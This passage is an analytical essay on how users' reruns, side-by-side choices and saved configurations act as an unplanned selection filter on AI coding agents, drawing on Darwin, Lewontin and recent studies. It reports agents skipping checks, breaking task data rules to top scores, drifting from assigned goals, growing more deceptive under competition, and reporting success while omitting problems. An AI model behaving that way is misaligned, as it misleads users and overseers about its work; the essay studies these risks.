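# How users select among AI agent runs by retrying, choosing, rating, keeping and sharing

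## What it means for users to filter agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. An agent given the same task twice will usually approach it differently each time, and one run may succeed where the other fails. Users respond by discarding runs that went badly and keeping those that seem to have worked. Together, these decisions form a selection filter that lets only some agent behaviour through, although nobody designed it and few users would think of themselves as filtering.

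A developer, for example, asks a coding agent to fix a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code. On the first run, the agent edits the wrong file and the test still fails, so she discards the work and runs the agent again. This time the test passes, but the agent has rewritten half the login code. Before the third run, she adds a line to her request telling the agent to read the failing test before changing anything. The agent then fixes the test with a four-line change and writes a tidy summary. She keeps the work and clicks the thumbs-up button. She also posts the new line on a programming forum and adds it to a file of instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session.

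Her three runs each produced a trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the intermediate states and the final result. She read almost none of that and looked at the result, the part a user normally sees, which consists of the finished work, the agent's summary and any tests. The standing instructions are part of the agent's configuration, which is everything a user can keep between runs without changing the model itself. It includes instruction files, the choice of model, saved prompts, tools, memory and skills (saved packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task).

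A user may rerun, choose, rate, keep and share in a single afternoon. Rerunning and choosing affect which result the user ends up with, and some products have a command for choosing. The code editor Cursor can run the same task on several models at once, each in its own copy of the project, so that the user can pick the strongest result before applying any changes. Ratings go to the company behind the product. Users keep and share configurations, which affect future runs.

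### Why identical runs differ

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then draws a token from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token, two runs can still differ. The programs that run models on shared hardware round their arithmetic slightly differently from run to run, depending for instance on how they batch requests, and this can change which token is chosen. Tools can also vary in what they return or how long they take. Everything the agent writes or receives joins its context, the text on which the model bases its next step, so an early difference affects the steps that follow.

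Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded one such split in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on a small task in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At the 94th, the reasoning in one run moved on to searching for a certain class, while the other moved on to checking the source code. The first agent then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

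The same study measured how much this matters across 60,000 trajectories on a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The same agent's success rate could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one pass over the benchmark to another. For a user with a single task, the variation within each task is more relevant. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent on all five. On about 37 per cent of tasks, then, five attempts would give a mix of successes and failures, and a user who tries again has something to select from. For an agent built on the stronger Devstral-2, the share was about 27 per cent.

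Those models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and better agents fail less often, but the quality of their work still varies between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent software and model 52 times under fixed settings. They scored each improved program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the range of the six pairings' averages, 0.0095. When they compared pairings on the same model using three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. Office work looks no steadier. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another, from an identical starting state.

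One good run after the developer added her extra line is very weak evidence that the line did anything, because she might have got the four-line fix on the third try anyway.

### Variation, success and inheritance

Biologists have a fairly exact account of when selection produces lasting change. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) stated three conditions without reference to genes: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differing success), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do (inheritance). The population evolves while all three conditions hold.

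Lewontin's conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he counts cultural as well as genetic transmission. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, a saved prompt that people copy often will become more common relative to one they rarely copy, even if nobody compares the two.

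A single retry has variation, since the runs differ, and differing success, since the user accepts one and discards another, but it lacks inheritance. If the developer had pressed the button three times without adding her line, the first two runs would not have influenced the third, and the third would not influence next week's run.

Suppose an agent skips a check in one run in ten, and users are twice as likely to accept a run that skips it, perhaps because it finishes sooner. This factor of two is the acceptance ratio. Of the accepted runs, 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, will have skipped the check. This is one-off selection, because it makes skipped checks more common in the accepted work, which may be bad enough, but the agent still skips the check in one in ten of its next runs.

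Selection is cumulative when each round starts from what the previous round kept. With the same factor of two and perfect inheritance, the odds of a skipped check double every round, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9. The share of runs that skip the check rises from 10 per cent to 18, 31, 47, 64 and, after five rounds, 78. Weaker inheritance slows the rise, and with no inheritance the share never rises above 18 per cent. Lewontin gives a real example of compounding in the evening primrose, where pollen carrying one form of a gene outcompetes pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed that advantage, it would cut the losing form's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations.

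Agents reproduce through their configurations rather than their runs. A line in an instruction file carries over to the next run, and its owner may edit it or a stranger may copy it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses "lineage" for a population of this sort, such as the successive versions of an agent configuration, and models the case in which the agent's users give out the rewards. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who imitate the assistant set-ups of more successful peers. Both papers model what selection would favour, without measuring what users do.

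*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) deliberately combines Lewontin's three conditions by copying the system prompts (standing instructions) of successful agents with small mutations. It also includes a neutral control in which prompts vary and are passed on without incentives, because the mutations may be biased, which could steadily change prompts in one direction without selection. Likewise, if people's saved instructions grow longer or stricter over a year, that alone doesn't show selection for length or strictness.

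### Breeders without a plan

The closest older description of what the developer did is Charles Darwin's account of unconscious selection in *The Origin of Species* (1859). Darwin contrasts the breeder who works methodically towards a new strain with the owner who just wants good animals. A man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, with "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". Darwin argues that this habit, continued for long enough, alters the breed anyway.

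His best example is two flocks of Leicester sheep, which Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess had each bred for more than fifty years purely from one famous breeder's stock. The flocks came to look like quite different varieties, though neither man could have expected or even wished for this. Two users who start with the same agent and each keep whatever suits them could end up with different agents in much the same way.

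Darwin also observed that a breeder can hardly select any difference except one that shows on the outside, and "rarely cares for what is internal". The developer, who checked the result but not the trajectory, was in the same position. Selection may still change internal traits, because parts of an animal vary together, a pattern Darwin attributed to laws of "correlation of growth". It is harder to say whether selecting attractive results could also select for an agent's goals in this way, or whether users only ever select the results.

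Filtering agent runs differs from breeding animals because users can also write instructions. A pigeon fancier who wanted a broader tail had to wait until a bird hatched with a slightly unusual one, whereas the developer wrote down what she wanted before the third run began. Some of the change in a configuration is therefore directed, because a person writes for a particular outcome before anyone keeps or discards the attempt. An outside observer can't easily tell how much of a later change in behaviour came from the writing and how much from the keeping. A supplier can also replace the model under an old instruction file at any time, whereas no one replaces all of a breeder's dogs at once.

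In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. Users fall between the two. They make every choice themselves, as breeders do, but no one sets a common criterion for them or keeps track of the population being selected.

### Drift, and why the filter might matter

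Filtering agent runs would become a concern if the runs differed in the agent's goal as well as in the quality of its fixes. An agent's goal here means what its behaviour tends to bring about across situations, with no claim about inner experience. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as "an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time". They put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and then sent them news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered a change. The drift score compares an agent's spending with that in an undisturbed run. An agent that normally puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that fit its goal, but only 60 per cent under pressure, scores 0.2. All four models tested, which dated from 2024, drifted to some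 degree. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it only plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, though a more forceful prompt lowered them considerably.

Drift causes small departures from the assigned goal that are random with respect to what users want. A few of them make a result look better. Users keep the configurations behind those results, and later runs start from there. The worry is that after enough rounds of this filtering, an agent might behave, persistently and across tasks, as if it had a strategy for winning acceptance, even though nobody trained it or asked it to. For example, it might report success confidently and leave out problems.

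The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general principle that we should expect AI systems to contain whatever patterns lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. The essay is mainly about training. It treats selection through a shared memory as an extension, and calls current discussion of such cultural processes "quite speculative". The principle applies widely because it doesn't assume that the agent is scheming or the user is careless. This breadth also makes it easy to misuse, since almost any stubborn habit can be attributed to selection once someone has noticed it.

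There is some evidence that selecting for success could favour deception or rule-breaking. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), which covered 50 scenarios and 6 agents, agents that revised their own strategies under competition became more deceptive, even where honest strategies remained viable. But the experimenters set up both the competition and the carry-over of strategies, and ordinary users may supply little of either. The flight-delay runs are closer to everyday use. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked a rule-breaker. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about intent, and a high score from a forbidden shortcut need not involve any change of goal.

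Newer agents drift much less than those of 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the share-trading test under pressure and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models. They then had the same models take over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Several continued in the drifted direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A model that doesn't drift on its own may still inherit drift from the record of earlier work.

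The latest figures come from agents that build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had a language model review samples of the agents' operations, and report that 96 to 100 per cent still served the task. The few real violations were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when asked only for a plan.

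Like Darwin's fancier, users can select only from the variations that appear, and on those figures long runs produce few departures from the goal. Those departures occur where a person judging the finished game would never look. That person would not reject them, and would favour them only if they also changed the game. How often they do so is an open question.

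## Rerunning until a result is accepted

A rare departure becomes more common in accepted work only if users are more likely to accept runs that contain it than runs that don't. The increase is easiest to calculate for rerunning. The user runs the agent, inspects the result, and accepts it if it seems good enough. Otherwise, the user discards it and runs the agent again.

### The acceptance ratio

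Let a share p of an agent's runs have some trait, meaning any property in which runs differ, visible or hidden. Users accept a run that has the trait with probability a₁ and a run that lacks it with probability a₀. Out of all runs, a fraction p·a₁ has the trait and passes inspection, and a fraction (1 − p)·a₀ lacks it and passes. The share of accepted runs with the trait is therefore

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

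The result is easier to read as odds, which come from dividing the accepted runs that have the trait by the accepted runs that lack it:

odds among accepted runs = p / (1 − p) × a₁ / a₀

The first factor is the odds among all runs. The second, a₁/a₀, is the acceptance ratio.

Suppose an agent skips a check in only 2 per cent of its runs, and users accept 90 per cent of the runs that skip it and 60 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 skip the check, and users accept 180 of them. They accept 5,880 of the remaining 9,800. So 180 of the 6,060 accepted runs, or 3.0 per cent, skip the check. If users notice the omission, dislike it and accept only 10 per cent of these runs, the share falls to 20 in 5,900, or about 0.3 per cent.

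In the first case, users can favour runs with skipped checks without wanting the checks to be skipped or even knowing that they were. They only have to like something that tends to come with skipped checks, such as a tidier summary. A trait that doesn't affect anything users inspect has an acceptance ratio of 1, and its share stays at 2 per cent however selective they are. A single round of selection also has a fairly weak effect on the share of a rare trait. The ratio would have to be 49 for skipped checks to appear in half of the accepted runs.

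### More retries or a different rule

If the runs are independent, a user who is prepared to rerun ten times filters no harder than one who stops after two. A result that she accepts on the fifth attempt is exactly as likely to have skipped the check as one that she accepts on the first. To reach the fifth attempt, she must reject the first four, and the chance of that is the same whether or not the fifth run skips the check. The earlier rejections therefore don't change the proportion of accepted runs that skipped it.

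Retries do change how many tasks end in accepted work. In the figures above, users accept 60.6 per cent of runs. If they try each task only once, 1.8 per cent of tasks end in accepted work with a skipped check. If they retry until they accept a run, that figure rises to 3.0 per cent, because every task then ends in accepted work.

The mix among accepted runs changes only if the user's rule changes in a way that alters the ratio. The table compares four possible rules for the same agent, which skips the check 2 per cent of the time.

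| Rule | Accepts runs that skip the check | Accepts other runs | Acceptance ratio | Share of accepted runs that skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Twice as strict about everything | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Stricter only towards runs that did the check | 90% | 30% | 3 | 5.8% |
| Notices the omission and dislikes it | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.3% |

A user who becomes twice as hard to please in general will rerun more often but end up with the same mix of runs that did the check and runs that didn't. She can make that mix worse if she starts rejecting any run whose summary mentions an open problem, because she will mostly reject runs that did the check and found problems to mention.

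Users also get tired of retrying. If the user applies the original rule twice and then accepts whatever the third attempt produces, the share is 2.8 per cent, slightly nearer the agent's own rate. Differences in task difficulty can also mislead anyone who studies logs. An agent may skip checks more often on hard tasks, which also take more attempts. Results that users accepted late would then contain more skipped checks than results they accepted early, even though retrying did not cause the difference.

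### Blind and corrected retries

All of this describes a blind rerun, in which the agent gets the same request from the same starting point, with no trace of the failed attempt. In a corrected retry, the user has added information, repaired part of the code, or left the failure in the conversation for the agent to read. The developer with the flaky test first made a blind rerun, then a corrected retry with her added line.

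A correction changes p itself, before anyone accepts or rejects the new run. Suppose the user writes that the agent must not skip the check, and this lowers the rate of skipping from 2 per cent to 0.5. Under the original rule, the share among accepted runs drops to about 0.7 per cent. If she writes only that the tests are still failing, the pressure to get them to pass might instead raise the rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The share among accepted runs then rises to 5.9 per cent. Her acceptance ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to her message.

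Users normally seem to retry by correcting the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public record of how people respond to coding agents. Its data come from developers who install Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs each agent session and links it to the resulting commits, the sets of changes saved to a project's history. As of September 2026, the collection holds almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69 per cent of the sessions use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the figures on how users respond come only from those sessions.

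Users pushed back on what the agent did in 45.7 per cent of turns, through corrections, rejections or failure reports. In a correction, the user supplies something the agent lacked or redirects it ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses or reverts the work without offering a remedy ("put it back the way it was"). In a failure report, the user says that something is broken ("it's still crashing"). Users also interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. Interruptions and pushback together account for 50.2 per cent of prompts, and both rates stayed fairly steady from January to September.

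The 45.7 per cent figure combines the three kinds of pushback, which would affect later runs differently. A correction steers the next attempt in a direction the user has specified. A failure report leaves the agent free to stop the complaint by any means, including a bad fix. A rejection is closest to the blind loop, where a result is simply discarded. SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* dataset card for the April release lists a pushback label for each prompt, so researchers can count the three kinds separately.

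The labels, which a small language model (Qwen3.5-9B) assigned, are not fully reliable. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 79 per cent of the time on whether a prompt was pushback and 67 per cent of the time on which kind. Its instructions also count a change of mind as a correction, so a prompt such as "on second thought, skip the tests" is pushback even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The pushback rate therefore measures how often users redirect agents, and it overstates how often they find fault.

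In one recorded session, the user asked for an update to a README file and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. This was nearly a blind rerun, except that the false start was still in the conversation. Interruptions are also common when an agent finishes a plan and starts to carry it out. The tool call that marks this step makes up 0.1 per cent of all calls, but 14.7 per cent of the last calls before an interruption. These users are judging the run by its plan, before there is any result to inspect. Pushback reached 74 per cent for work on user interfaces, where mistakes are easy to see. Pushback was as high for another topic, but most of its prompts came from a single repository, so topic may not fully explain the rate.

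Despite this friction, most recorded sessions end reasonably well. A language model that scored each session from 0 to 100 gave 87.5 per cent of them at least 50. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) found the same pattern in a small controlled study. Researchers built web applications with GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, and asked for corrections until each application passed a fixed validation procedure. Every application eventually passed, after an average of 0.33 to 3.33 corrective rounds per project. Because the researchers told the agents what was wrong each time, these counts don't measure how many blind reruns the same projects would have needed.

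### Accepting part of a run

Commits show that users can keep part of a run, whereas the blind loop accepts or rejects the whole run. Baumann and colleagues replayed every file edit an agent had made, in order, tagged each line by who had introduced it, and compared the outcome with what the developer committed. Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4 per cent survived. Users deleted 29.8 per cent before committing, and agents had already overwritten 8.1 per cent, typically after a user told them to redo something. Users edited the small remainder by hand.

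The figure covers the 47.7 per cent of sessions that the researchers could match cleanly to commits. Deleted code might also survive in reworked form, but this seems rare. In an audit of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit at all. The survival rate was 44.3 per cent in the April release. The rise since then could be due to better agents, or to a sample that more than tripled in size and drew on a different mix of tools.

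A user who commits three fifths of a run's lines has accepted only part of the run. The arithmetic still works if it is applied to lines instead of runs, with a₁ and a₀ as the chances that each of the two kinds of line survives. It works less well for a skipped check, which is a trait of the trajectory and not of any particular line. A developer can discard two fifths of the code for good reasons and still commit work that nobody checked, so partial acceptance probably brings the acceptance ratio of such traits closer to 1.

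The sample is limited to early adopters who work in public and agreed to be logged, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. More seriously, the data omit outright rejections, because a session's log never reaches a commit if the user abandons the agent's output entirely. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would drop from 73.2 to 58.6 if abandoned sessions, scored at zero, made up a fifth of the true total.

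For estimating an acceptance ratio, the gap is worse than a bias in the average. The ratio equals the odds of the trait among accepted runs divided by its odds among all runs. A collection that is missing the worst runs represents accepted runs fairly but distorts the odds among all runs. If users are unusually likely to abandon runs that skip a check, the logs would make them look more tolerant of skipped checks than they are.

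### Failures that stay in the conversation

Most corrected retries take place in the same session, so the agent reads its own failed attempt before making the next one. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a minimal model of how this can make the next attempt more likely to fail. An attempt is a chain of T tool calls and succeeds only if every call does. In a clean context, each call fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failed attempt, the error rate per call rises to ε₁ throughout the next attempt.

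Suppose a task requires a chain of 20 calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of error in a clean context and a 3 per cent chance after a failed attempt. The first attempt succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and each later attempt in the same conversation only 54 per cent. Three attempts in one contaminated conversation leave 3.8 per cent of tasks unsolved, about six times the 0.6 per cent left by three independent attempts. These error rates are illustrative, and real ones will depend on the model and the task.

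Reasonable evidence supports the direction of the effect. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states as an inequality that, on average, a model is less likely to answer correctly when it sees the user's messages together with its own earlier replies than when it sees the user's messages alone. The earlier replies contain the model's guesses about what the user wanted, which keep influencing it after the user has cleared them up. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a language model to review 150 real chatbot conversations and found this problem in roughly 14 per cent of turns. Most often, the chatbot repeated the content or style of an earlier answer although the user had tried to correct it. Those were chats, however, and an agent can also test its work against files and error messages.

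Agents don't always make good use of that advantage. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents built on small models are more likely to repeat a failed tool call if it stays visible in the context, so attempts within one trajectory are not independent. *Failure as a Process* (2026) similarly finds that command-line coding agents that had settled on the wrong cause of a problem kept producing plausible repairs for that cause, and that further attempts rarely helped. Error signals were about as common in failed runs (72 per cent) as in successful ones (74 per cent), so the outcome depended on whether the agent acted on them.

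In the blind loop, a discarded run has no effect on later runs, but in a continuing session it stays in the context and can make the next run resemble it unless the user's complaint has a stronger influence. Later runs can therefore inherit traits from work the user rejected, which makes rejection a weaker filter against traits that users notice and dislike. Starting a fresh session removes this problem but loses anything useful the agent had learned.

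Starting a fresh session doesn't guarantee an independent result either. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and looked for breakdowns that a developer had visibly objected to. The probability of a breakdown was 0.519 when the previous session in the same repository had one, and 0.336 when it didn't. Mistakes in running commands, such as wrong paths, were especially persistent. Some of this may be carry-over between sessions, and some may be because certain repositories are consistently hard for agents. Either way, a user who starts again in the same project is unlikely to get an entirely independent result.

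Where a retry starts also matters. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compares restarting from scratch with restoring a snapshot of the whole machine and branching from there. Restoring helped mainly when the useful progress was outside the code repository, in databases or running services. Graviet works for Daytona, which makes the snapshots. A user who restores a snapshot keeps the good first part of a run and reruns only the rest. If the agent skipped a check before the snapshot, every branch starts with that check missing, no matter how many times the user reruns from there.

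### The rates nobody has published

No company or research group appears to have published how often users rerun an agent on an unchanged request. Vendors presumably know, since their software handles every regenerate or rewind command. The public data are less complete. The fields in SALT-NLP's dataset card cover prompts that users typed while the agent was busy and then withdrew, but not regenerating, undoing or rewinding.

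Descriptions of the tools don't supply the missing information. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, that takes a snapshot of the project at every step that changes a file and restores the files when the user types an undo command. The quick undo list holds the last 50 operations, and OpenDev's developers say users rarely need to go back more than about a dozen. They don't report how often users undo changes. This kind of undo also restores only files, so unless the product removes the failed exchange from the conversation too, that exchange stays in the agent's context and can affect the next attempt.

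Tang and colleagues could see even less of what users do outside the chat. Only 9.33 per cent of the 16,118 breakdowns in their data had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed 91.49 per cent after the developer pushed back and 2.99 per cent unprompted, and the developer took over in the other 5.52 per cent. Their method counts a takeover only if the developer mentions it in a prompt, so it misses anyone who clicks undo, repairs the code without saying so or gives up. The true share of takeovers is therefore almost certainly higher. The recorded share was 13.33 per cent where the agent had done more than it was asked to, probably because undoing the extra work is easier than telling the agent how to undo it. Users repair code by hand often enough that researchers have built a benchmark, *SWE-Touch* (2026), to test coding agents in a workspace where the user also edits the code.

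The rates that companies do publish may be misleading. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports on a creative assistant that both finds and generates designs. Users of its chat reformulated their requests 44.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 per cent for people browsing a gallery of search results. A new query in the gallery generally means that the results were no good, whereas in the chat it mostly means that the user liked the output and wanted to adjust it, for example by making it bluer. The chat's abandonment rate, 59.5 per cent, is overstated because the software logs exports under a different session, so it counts users who leave the chat to export a design as having abandoned it.

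Even complete logs would not be enough to measure an acceptance ratio properly, because a user's reply depends on the run she has just seen. The same user would have to see runs with and without a given trait. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) come close to this with simulated users in *SWE-WhatIf*. They used language models to extract from each of 89 recorded sessions what the user wanted, the criteria for accepting the work, and when the user would raise or drop a request. They then replayed each session with two versions of an agent, one instructed to repeat the actions the real user had pushed back on and the other instructed to avoid them.

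The researchers scored each replay by the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and marked it down if the simulated user had to send more messages than the real one had. The agent that avoided the unwelcome actions did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, winning 66.3 per cent of comparisons with ties counted as half. This preference is clear but modest, given that the two agents differed in exactly the behaviour the user had complained about. The score also measures success and effort rather than acceptance, and the simulated users sometimes asked for extra work that the real ones had not requested. Since the researchers chose only actions that had drawn an objection, the experiment gives no estimate for traits that users fail to notice.

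## Picking one result from several parallel runs

A user who reruns an agent sees one result at a time. Some tools instead run the same prompt several times in parallel, with each run in a separate copy of the project, so that the user can compare the changes and apply one set. Developers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of runs.

In Cursor, the user types the command `/best-of-n`, a list of models and the task. Each model works in its own copy of the code, called a worktree. According to Cursor's *Worktrees* documentation page, the user has to bring the winner's changes into her main copy herself. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes a similar option, `--attempts`, which requests up to four solutions to a task that the coding agent Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud. The user browses the finished work in her terminal and applies what she wants. Because `--attempts` takes a number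 rather than a list of models, it suits repeated runs of one agent, whereas Cursor's command compares different models.

### The arithmetic of choosing the best-looking run

Suppose a user scores each run by how good its result looks, and the scores follow a normal distribution. Choosing the best-looking of several runs then raises the expected score above average. If the correlation between looks and real quality is r, the expected gain in quality is r times the expected gain in looks, with both measured in standard deviations. The table shows both gains for r = 0.5. Its last column shows how often the chosen run has a trait that occurs in 2 per cent of runs and always gets a run chosen over runs without it.

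| Runs compared | Gain in looks | Gain in real quality | Choices with the 2% trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 7.8% |

The same multiplication also applies to traits the user never inspects. If thoroughness had a correlation of −0.2 with looks, the best-looking of four runs would be about 0.2 standard deviations less thorough than average. If the correlation were zero, choosing by looks would not change average thoroughness.

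The last column assumes that the user always prefers runs with the trait, and so chooses one whenever at least one candidate has it. If 2 per cent of runs have the trait, the probability that all four candidates lack it is 0.98⁴, or 92.2 per cent, so the user chooses a run with the trait 7.8 per cent of the time.

When a user picks one of N parallel runs, N affects the mix of chosen runs, because each run has to beat the others and a larger N makes that harder. With retrying, the number of attempts made no difference to the mix of accepted runs, because the user held every run to the same standard. N also limits how much picking can increase the share of a trait. Choosing among four runs can at most quadruple it, while the acceptance ratio in retrying has no such limit.

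Few traits make a run win every comparison. If 2 per cent of runs skipped a check, and those runs won 60 per cent of their comparisons with runs that did it, choosing between two runs would raise the share of selected runs that skipped it to only 2.4 per cent. Choosing works better against faults that users can see. If a fault appears in 30 per cent of runs and always loses, a user choosing among four runs ends up with it only when all four have it, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time.

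### What sways a side-by-side choice

A result's position on the screen can strongly affect whether users pick it. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 1,642 programmers an editor extension that showed two code completions from different models, one above the other. The programmers accepted 11,604 completions, and 86 per cent of these were the top one. Quality cannot explain this, because the order was random and the top completion was no better on average. If some votes went to the top completion regardless of quality and the rest depended only on quality, the first group made up about 72 per cent of votes. Accepting the top completion took one key press and accepting the bottom one took two, but the median user spent six seconds before accepting the top one, so Chi and colleagues doubt that the choice was a reflex.

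Choosing by position weakens selection, because randomly assigned positions are unrelated to any trait. If people made 72 per cent of choices by position, a trait found in 2 per cent of candidates that always won on merit would appear in about 2.5 per cent of chosen results with two candidates, instead of 4.0 per cent. The observed choices were between short completions that appeared while people typed, but someone who has waited for two agents to finish has more reason to look at both results.

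The closest evidence on full agent runs comes from data analysis. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let 779 users submit their own data and questions, then choose between two complete analyses without knowing which models had produced them. An average run took 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls. Users chose the analysis that had taken longer in 69.3 per cent of 2,038 votes. With the models and the other measured features held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of figures was associated with 68 per cent higher odds of winning, and the same increase in tables with 58 per cent higher odds. Extra words and pages had no clear effect of their own. Users who gave reasons mentioned completeness most often (60.9 per cent), ahead of accuracy (48.5 per cent).

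Reports with more figures may simply be better overall, so Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5 per cent of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 68 to 78 per cent. The sample is too small to distinguish the users' rate from 50 per cent. The comparison also favours the judges, because they decided which report was more correct. Even so, users showed no sign of preferring the more correct report in these pairs.

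Experts seldom choose an answer they consider less accurate or more harmful. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 choices by clinicians between two answers to medical prompts, and analysed 5,168 for which the same clinician had rated both answers. The clinicians chose the answer they had rated as less accurate only 2.1 per cent of the time, and the one they had rated as more harmful 4.0 per cent. However, in 19.8 per cent of choices, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, although clarity and completeness are also partly matters of quality.

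Presentation probably influences users' choices most when the candidates seem equal in substance. This will often happen with parallel runs of a good agent, where every candidate passes the tests.

Individual style features have fairly small effects on which answer people choose in ordinary chat. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous chatbots. With other features held constant, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 52.6 per cent. The same increase in length was associated with 8.3 per cent higher odds. Length matters even less in the data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

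The French votes also give some reason to expect that users will pay less attention to formatting in longer work. The advantage of bold text was 15.8 per cent after a single exchange but 3.1 per cent in conversations with several exchanges. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make them pay less attention to formatting.

Speed can count for or against a run, depending on when the tool lets people vote. In Arena Mode, a feature of the code editor Windsurf, users can vote as soon as the first agent finishes. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in a week and says that, for a large share of tasks, either the first result was good enough that speed decided the vote or the slower result wasn't enough better to justify the wait. Cognition has an interest in this finding, since it owns Windsurf and its own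 fast model ranked well, but the finding is plausible. An agent that finishes sooner by skipping a check would benefit from early voting. It would probably lose in DSArena, where users compared complete analyses and tended to prefer the longer run.

### Choosing a run or choosing a model

Two runs of the same model share the same training, so a user choosing between them can only favour one way of doing the task over another. A user choosing between different models is mostly choosing a supplier, and gets all the habits of that supplier's model, including those that played no part in the comparison.

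In the French votes, the advantage of bold text fell from 29.1 per cent to 11.0 per cent when Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for which model had written each answer. Much of the apparent preference for bold text was therefore a preference for certain models, which may have used a lot of it but won for other reasons.

A user can also easily keep her preference for the winning model by making it her default, and every later run will then show that model's habits. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026), which announced Windsurf's Arena Mode, explains that votes update a personal ranking of models as well as a global one. However, a single win is weak evidence for switching, because the winner may just have had a lucky run, as often happened in the flight-delay experiment.

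Choices can also accumulate within one conversation. According to Windsurf's *Arena Mode* documentation, clicking the button for the better response discards the other conversations and makes every model continue from the chosen one.

Suppose that in each round every candidate has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a shortcut, that a candidate with the shortcut always wins the comparison, and that the shortcut then stays in the code. After five rounds, the shortcut is in place in 9.6 per cent of conversations with a single agent and 18.3 per cent of those with two candidates per round. The user could not then reject it by picking a different candidate, because all later candidates would share it.

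### When the tool recommends a winner

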